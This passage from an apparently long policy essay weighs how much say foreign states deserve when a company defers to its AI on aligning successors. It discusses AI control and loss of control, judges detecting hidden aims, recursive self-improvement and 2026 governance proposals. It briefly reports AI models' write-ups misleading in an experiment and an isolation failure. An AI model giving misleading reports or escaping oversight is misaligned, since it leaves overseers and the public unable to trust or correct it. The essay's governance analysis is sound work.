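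| 0.01% | $1,000 | $20 billion | $7.7 trillion |
| 0.001% | $100 | $2 billion | $770 billion |

A company worth $1 trillion could afford only the amount in the last row. Even these prices may be too low. Regulators use $10 million for small risks to some of the population, and a woman who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying might want much more if her children and everyone she knew would die too. State A could reduce the bill by valuing lives according to income, but it would then pay less for endangering people in poor countries because they were poor.

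The levy would still have one clear advantage, because the company could pay less by keeping human checks if they lower the risk. Somebody other than the company would have to estimate that risk.

Suppose State A offers $1,000 to each person in State B for a risk of 0.01%, and State B's government accepts. If State A would otherwise have postponed the plan, the acceptance is some evidence that State B expects to be better off. The deal would resemble the exchanges of risks and benefits that Hansson thinks can justify exposing people to danger. But if State A would have gone ahead anyway, State B was choosing between the risk with $1,000 and the same risk without it. Almost any government would take the money, so nobody could infer from the acceptance that its people thought the risk worthwhile.

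Poverty makes acceptance even harder to interpret. Where $1,000 is a year's income, people may agree to a danger that State A's own citizens would refuse for the same sum. Forbidding them to agree would be condescending, since poor people already take dangerous jobs for money, and a ban could leave them with the danger and no payment. But someone who turns down a dangerous job avoids the danger, while a country that rejects State A's offer would still face the risk if State A went ahead. State A could also sign up the poorest governments first and then tell the others that most of the world had agreed.

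State A could make the offer more credible by paying the same amount per person everywhere, including at home, and finding out whether its own citizens would accept it. It should also let State B take the money without giving up the right to sue or to see the safety evidence, because otherwise the offer would look much more like payment for State B's silence.

State B might do better to ask State A to spend the money on reducing the risk. The $20 billion in the table would pay many people to examine the successor, and any danger they removed would be gone for everyone, including people in countries that State A had offered nothing. This would work only if people could still check the successor given enough time and staff, so State B should find out whether they can before it discusses a price.

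## How much say should people abroad have?

State B can't find out whether people could still check the successor until State A's company tells it how the model reached its verdict and who has examined the evidence. A right to that information would be the weakest say outsiders could have in the decision, and a right to forbid the plan would be the strongest. State B argued only that State A owes outsiders a say. A stronger say requires more from the argument's premises and places a greater burden on State A.

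### From information to a veto

If State A only had to share information, its company would disclose that it relies on the model's verdicts, how it tested the model and what went wrong. State B can justify asking for this if deference could lead to a catastrophe that crosses borders. Similarly, someone who stores explosives in a garage should tell the neighbours, even if the neighbours have no right to stop it. State A would have some paperwork to do, and rivals might learn a little about its company's methods. State B could use the information to keep the company's products out of its hospitals and power grid, which might limit the damage from a small failure but wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence. A disclosure can also mislead without being false, as the AI models' write-ups did in Owen and Bye's experiment.

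Notice before the decision would give State B time to object, prepare and look for allies. State B should ask for it only if State A might still change its mind or State B could use the time well. By giving notice, State A would tell its rivals when it expects to speed up, and they might hurry to do so first. The main difficulty is that a company may start deferring to its model gradually, without ever deciding to. It might let the model sort the evidence, later let it write the analysis, and eventually stop checking the analysis. State A would therefore have to tie the notice to something people can observe, such as the point at which staff can no longer reproduce the model's main findings. The model's capability would be easier to measure but less relevant, since a company can keep human judges for a very capable model or stop checking a weaker one.

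In a consultation, State A would hear State B's objections before deciding and answer them in writing. State B would need a reason why its view deserves an answer, such as that its people haven't agreed to a grave risk or that customary law requires consultation. The process would delay State A by some months and leave a record of its reasoning that its own voters could read. That record may be the most valuable part, because if State A has to explain why it puts the risk at 0.01%, someone may find a mistake. But consultation gives State B no veto, so State A could answer the objections and still go ahead as planned.

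Independent verification means that evaluators who answer to neither the company nor State A's government examine the evidence themselves. State B can ask for this without claiming any right to decide. It only has to argue that it can't rely on State A's word, which is easy to defend if State A expects a large share of the gain and chooses what evidence to release. State A would have to give the evaluators access to its company's computers and wait for them to finish.

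Verification is hardest in the case that worries State B most, when the company's own staff can't check the model's verdict. Visiting experts probably can't check it either, and they may have to rely on another AI with the same blind spots. They could still find out whether the company ran the tests it described and whether anyone on its staff can explain the verdict. Both are much easier to establish than whether the successor is aligned. State B also needs to see the findings, and a company may redact them, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

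Under a joint decision, State A couldn't go ahead without the support of an agreed share of other governments. State B would have to show that outsiders are entitled to a say in the decision because the risk to them is grave and nobody could compensate them for it. Either state might lose the vote, even though the company is State A's. If votes were allocated by population, State B's 20 million people would have 0.25% of them, and most of the world might accept a risk that State B wouldn't. A small country could easily get more protection from honest inspectors than from a vote.

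If State B had a veto, nobody could outvote it. To justify having a veto, State B would need to show that stopping is always acceptable, whatever the effect on patients waiting for a cure or on the race with State C. It would also have to accept that every other country, including State C, has the same right. One government could then block a plan that made everyone safer, either by mistake or because it wanted State A to pay for its agreement. A veto would also be useless if State A's company deferred to its AI in secret.

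### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

Most of the proposals that governments and company leaders made in 2026 would give State B more information and some verification, but no part in the decision. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finnish and Norwegian leaders launched on 21 September, had the widest government support of these proposals. Its signatories that day were the president of the European Commission and 21 others from 20 countries. By 22 September they came from 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Neither the United States nor China had signed by 24 September.

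The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Of these proposals, convening states comes closest to consultation. But tests before deployment could come too late, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The signatories also don't mention companies letting one model judge the next.

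On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for safeguards on their own industry. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common standards for testing and for loss of control, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." *Statement* (Brakel, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, says both also proposed on-site inspectors. Their own companies would have to admit these inspectors, who would give other governments evidence but not a vote.

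Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. State B would recognise this as an offer of compensation instead of a say. The American government was more willing to talk to China, its main rival. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Such a mechanism would inform those two countries alone, after an incident had happened.

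Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made a complaint close to State B's in an open letter of 14 September. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks': Türk* (2026) quotes him as writing that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept". His remedies rely mainly on the few states that host leading developers. He wants these states to verify what companies' systems can do, and to make the companies report serious incidents and examine the effects on human rights. State A would therefore be regulating on State B's behalf. A week before the letter, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), Türk had asked countries in AI's supply chains to help agree on what the technology should never be permitted to do. State B might be one of those countries if it makes parts for the chips.

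Other proposals would protect State B without consulting it. According to Brakel, Türk wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers know how to make it safe. Three civil society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect, also urged limits in *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September. On the same day, in *Statement* (2026), Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called for a complete halt to recursive self-improvement and for every country to bar companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. In November the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

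A limit on recursive self-improvement would address State A's plan more directly than a rule about testing finished products, because approving each successor is central to that process. But the limit wouldn't give State B a say, since governments could agree on it without hearing from State B, and it would bind State A even if State B wanted the plan to go ahead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would do a great deal to protect people abroad but give them very little say. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and to require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored sites than the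 equivalent of 16 H100s, advanced AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty's Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and countries that refused to join might face sanctions.

Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can respond quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They admit that their treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, might expose secrets and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they expect less abuse than on the present course. The draft is also quickly becoming outdated, because it aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and Claude already leads some of that research at Anthropic.

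On 9 November six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) in Paris, along with several civil society groups. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which would cover misalignment and loss of control. They also promised independent evaluation by third parties, overseen by national authorities, and a public collection of "non-sensitive" findings. State B could compare one company's results with another's, but State A's regulator would still be in charge.

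China's position is less clear. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Such a stark warning in a party journal suggests China might be open to limits, but it isn't an offer to inform or consult anyone.

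The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes his proposed "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact bears on deference because a company that defers fully to its AI gives up control. Britain will pursue the compact while it chairs the G20 in 2027, so if State B isn't a member, it will need a member to speak for it. A day after Burnham's announcement, *OpenAI ve Anthropic* (Euronews, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted legal limits on superintelligent AI, which a national parliament could impose without consulting anyone abroad.

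Of these proposals, only the treaty by Scher and colleagues clearly gives a government power over another country's developers, and at first it reserves that power for the United States and China.

### A vote for everyone affected

If State B wants more than the right to send inspectors, it needs an argument that people abroad are entitled to take part in the decision. The best-known argument is the all-affected principle from democratic theory, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to help make it. State A's voters can't settle by a vote whether foreigners belong in the electorate, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on that question. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains that the principle appeals to philosophers because it seems to avoid this regress.

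The philosopher Robert Goodin has defended the principle at length. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he argues that territorial electorates once made sense because people mostly affected their neighbours. People who lived close together dealt with one another more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty. Distance now predicts these dealings much less well. State A's plan is an extreme example, since a hostile superintelligence would endanger a farmer in State B as much as people living next to the company's offices.

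It is less clear who counts as affected. Goodin's 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues for including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Suppose State A must choose between going ahead, which might kill people in State B, and waiting, which would let some patients die. If only the people actually affected could vote, nobody could list the voters until the vote was over, because the list would depend on the result. Goodin also includes everyone who might be affected by any proposal that could have been on the agenda, which makes the electorate enormous. For example, State A could have spent its road budget on clinics in State B, so people in State B have an interest in State A's roads.

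Goodin accepts the result, writing in a passage Lagerspetz quotes that we should in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He argues in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that the alternative is worse, though most people would take his conclusion about voting as proof that the principle is wrong. If democratic theorists have to accept existing electorates, they can't object to a country where only one person in a thousand may vote, and campaigners for women's suffrage were mistaken to appeal to democracy. He concedes that a worldwide electorate may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

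Lagerspetz finds a deeper problem. People wanted the principle to set an electorate's boundaries, but Goodin's version has none, and any workable version needs something else to set them. Lagerspetz also disputes Goodin's claim that including people with nothing at stake does no harm, which assumes that they would vote at random and cancel one another out. In Lagerspetz's example, a decision affects a thousand voters but not the other million. If the million voted out of prejudice, they would easily overrule the thousand. A worldwide vote on State A's plan might likewise depend on how many people disliked State A.

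Unequal votes might solve part of this. In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, Angell and Huseby would weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects her interests. People in State B would then have almost no influence over State A's roads but a lot over its plan to defer. In the earlier worked example, at a risk of 0.5%, people in State A face the same chance of death as everyone else but expect much more of the gain. If each vote were weighted by the voter's expected loss plus her expected gain, people in State A, who are 4% of the world's population, would have about 10% of the total vote. But the weights depend on the size of the risk and on who gets the benefits, and the two states disagree about both.

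State A might prefer the all-subjected principle, under which people should have a say in the laws that bind them, because its plan imposes no law on anyone in State B. However, Goodin points out that many states now claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for terrorism or for counterfeiting the state's currency, so this principle would also enlarge electorates. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of the principle and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

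The all-affected principle can also support something less than a vote. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) mention a right to speak in a council and rules that require decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. Fung and Gray begin with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the climate. Governments whose countries would suffer have no democratic way to influence him, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. State A should weigh the burden of consulting other governments against what they might do if it doesn't consult them.

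According to a 2021 blog summary of *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin thinks people harmed by a decision they can't vote on could instead be compensated under international law. This might work for overfishing, but nobody could compensate State B if its worst fear came true, so on Goodin's reasoning its people would still lack a substitute for a vote.

State B can limit its claim to influence over the rare decisions that expose its people to a grave risk of death. State A would still decide other matters, such as its roads, by itself. Lagerspetz criticizes the principle but thinks a much weaker form of it may be defensible. State B's narrower claim is enough to support consultation, but it doesn't by itself show that the influence has to be a vote, and State A has several objections to anything that strong.

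### State A's objections

State B can claim a right to be consulted, but not to decide, even if State A rejects any foreign authority over what its companies do at home. State B is sovereign too, and international law already limits what a state may let its companies do to neighbouring countries. Foreign inspectors and binding votes would restrict State A's control over its own territory, so State A would have to agree to them, as Canada did when it let American inspectors into the smelter at Trail.

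Rivals could also abuse a say in State A's decisions. If State B gets a say because its people might die, State C gets one for the same reason, and could raise endless questions or vote against State A until State C's own developer caught up. This is a very strong objection to a veto and a fairly strong one to a joint decision. It hardly applies to sharing information, and a deadline would keep the questions from going on indefinitely. State A could also insist that State C accept the same rules. Notice of State C's plans and inspectors in its laboratories might give State A less reason to hurry.

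Consultation could expose secrets that help rival developers, which was Anthropic's reason for its redactions. It could also expose details of how a model attacks computers, which could help criminals anywhere. Evaluators who promise confidentiality reduce these risks but don't remove them, and State B has to trust them when they say they have seen good evidence but can't describe it. State B most needs to know whether the company's staff can follow the model's analysis, and disclosing that would reveal little about how to build the model.

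The objection about delay is the most serious, because people may die while they wait. Suppose that an aligned superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. If a consultation postponed it by six months, about 31 million people would die in that time, so the consultation would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the AI prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, which is still optimistic, 0.04 points would be enough. Neither figure counts future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. Even with the 0.04-point threshold, a six-month delay can't be justified if the added risk is 0.01%, but it could be at 0.5% if the consultation removed a tenth of that risk.

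Delay may also let a more careless rival take the lead, which could raise the risk. State A can avoid much of the delay by starting early, since evaluators could work while the company continues its other work.

Outsiders may lack the expertise to judge the plan, but State A's company is badly placed to raise that objection, because its own staff won't be able to follow the model's analysis either. Estimating a risk takes technical knowledge, but that knowledge gives an engineer no special authority to decide whether a farmer in State B should bear it. State B still needs its own experts to judge whether State A's estimate is sound. The signatories of the September call want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Until State B has that access, its officials may ask an AI model to explain the evidence, and the model may well come from State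 A's company.

Finally, some governments don't represent their people. A dictator with a vote could trade it for surveillance software while his people still faced the same risk. This is a reason to be wary of giving governments votes or vetoes, but not of publishing information that anyone can read. State A could also consult scientists and citizens' groups in those countries. Excluding every undemocratic government would shut out people who already have no say at home. It would also shut out China, which Scher and colleagues consider essential to any agreement.

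### What State B should ask for

How much say State B may fairly ask for depends first on how much risk deference adds compared with what would happen otherwise, and then on whether people could undo a failure. The table shows the strongest kind of say that seems justified in each case, and each kind includes the weaker ones.

| Chance of failure that deference adds | People could undo the failure | The failure would be permanent |
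|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Information | Notice before the decision |
| 0.5% | Consultation | Independent verification |
| 5% | Independent verification | Joint decision |

If the chance of a permanent failure is 0.01%, a given person in State B is about as likely to die from one as to die in a traffic accident in a year. People in State B have a right to know about the danger, but a long delay would probably do more harm than State A's plan. State A should notify State B and continue while State B responds.

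At a risk of 0.5%, the plan could be good for State A and bad for nearly everyone else. State A has a motive to underestimate the danger, and a small error in its estimate could matter a great deal. State B can fairly ask State A to wait until independent evaluators have reported. State B doesn't need a vote at this stage, because the evaluators might find that the company can make the plan much safer, or that the risk is lower than State B feared.

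With the values in the worked example, a 5% chance of permanent failure would be a bad gamble even for State A. If State A still wants to go ahead, it has either misjudged the risk or is caught in a race, and in either case it should not decide alone for everyone else. It should need broad support from other governments, but no single government should have a veto, because one government's mistake could then keep everybody in a dangerous race. State B can reasonably demand broader support when waiting would do less harm.

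State B can ask for less if people could undo the failure, because it could object after the first accident and might get compensation. If the company let its model approve only successors that stay on isolated computers, and staff could return to the previous version at any time, consultation might be enough even at 0.5%. But isolation can fail, as OpenAI found, and the company could remove these safeguards one by one, so State B should ask for notice of each change.

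State B should choose a row based on the quality of State A's evidence. State A will say that the risk is 0.01%. It would have good evidence for a low figure if outside researchers had secretly given some test models hidden aims and the AI judge had detected nearly all of those aims, including unfamiliar kinds. This wouldn't prove that the judge would catch a cleverer successor, but State B could reasonably move towards the top row. If State A offers only the model's own report, or keeps its evidence secret, State B has no reason to accept the figure, but it can't conclude that the risk is 5% either. Poor evidence is mainly a reason to ask for verification, because governments that voted without better evidence would be guessing.

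State A plans to defer fully to its company's AI on alignment next year, based on an analysis that the company's staff can't check. A failure could be permanent, and nobody outside the company has seen the evidence. State B should therefore ask State A to give its reasons in writing and to let independent evaluators determine, before the plan begins, whether people could check the model's verdict given more time. If they could, State B should ask the company to take that time. If they couldn't, the evaluators won't be able to vouch for the successor model either, and State B would have good grounds to ask State A not to go ahead without broad agreement from other governments.

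State A can refuse all of this. State B could then close its market to the company, as Aguirre proposes, though losing one small country's customers is unlikely to change the company's mind. State B would have a better chance if it acted with other governments, particularly any that supply parts for the company's chips. Those governments will be more willing to help if State B has asked only for what the evidence supports.
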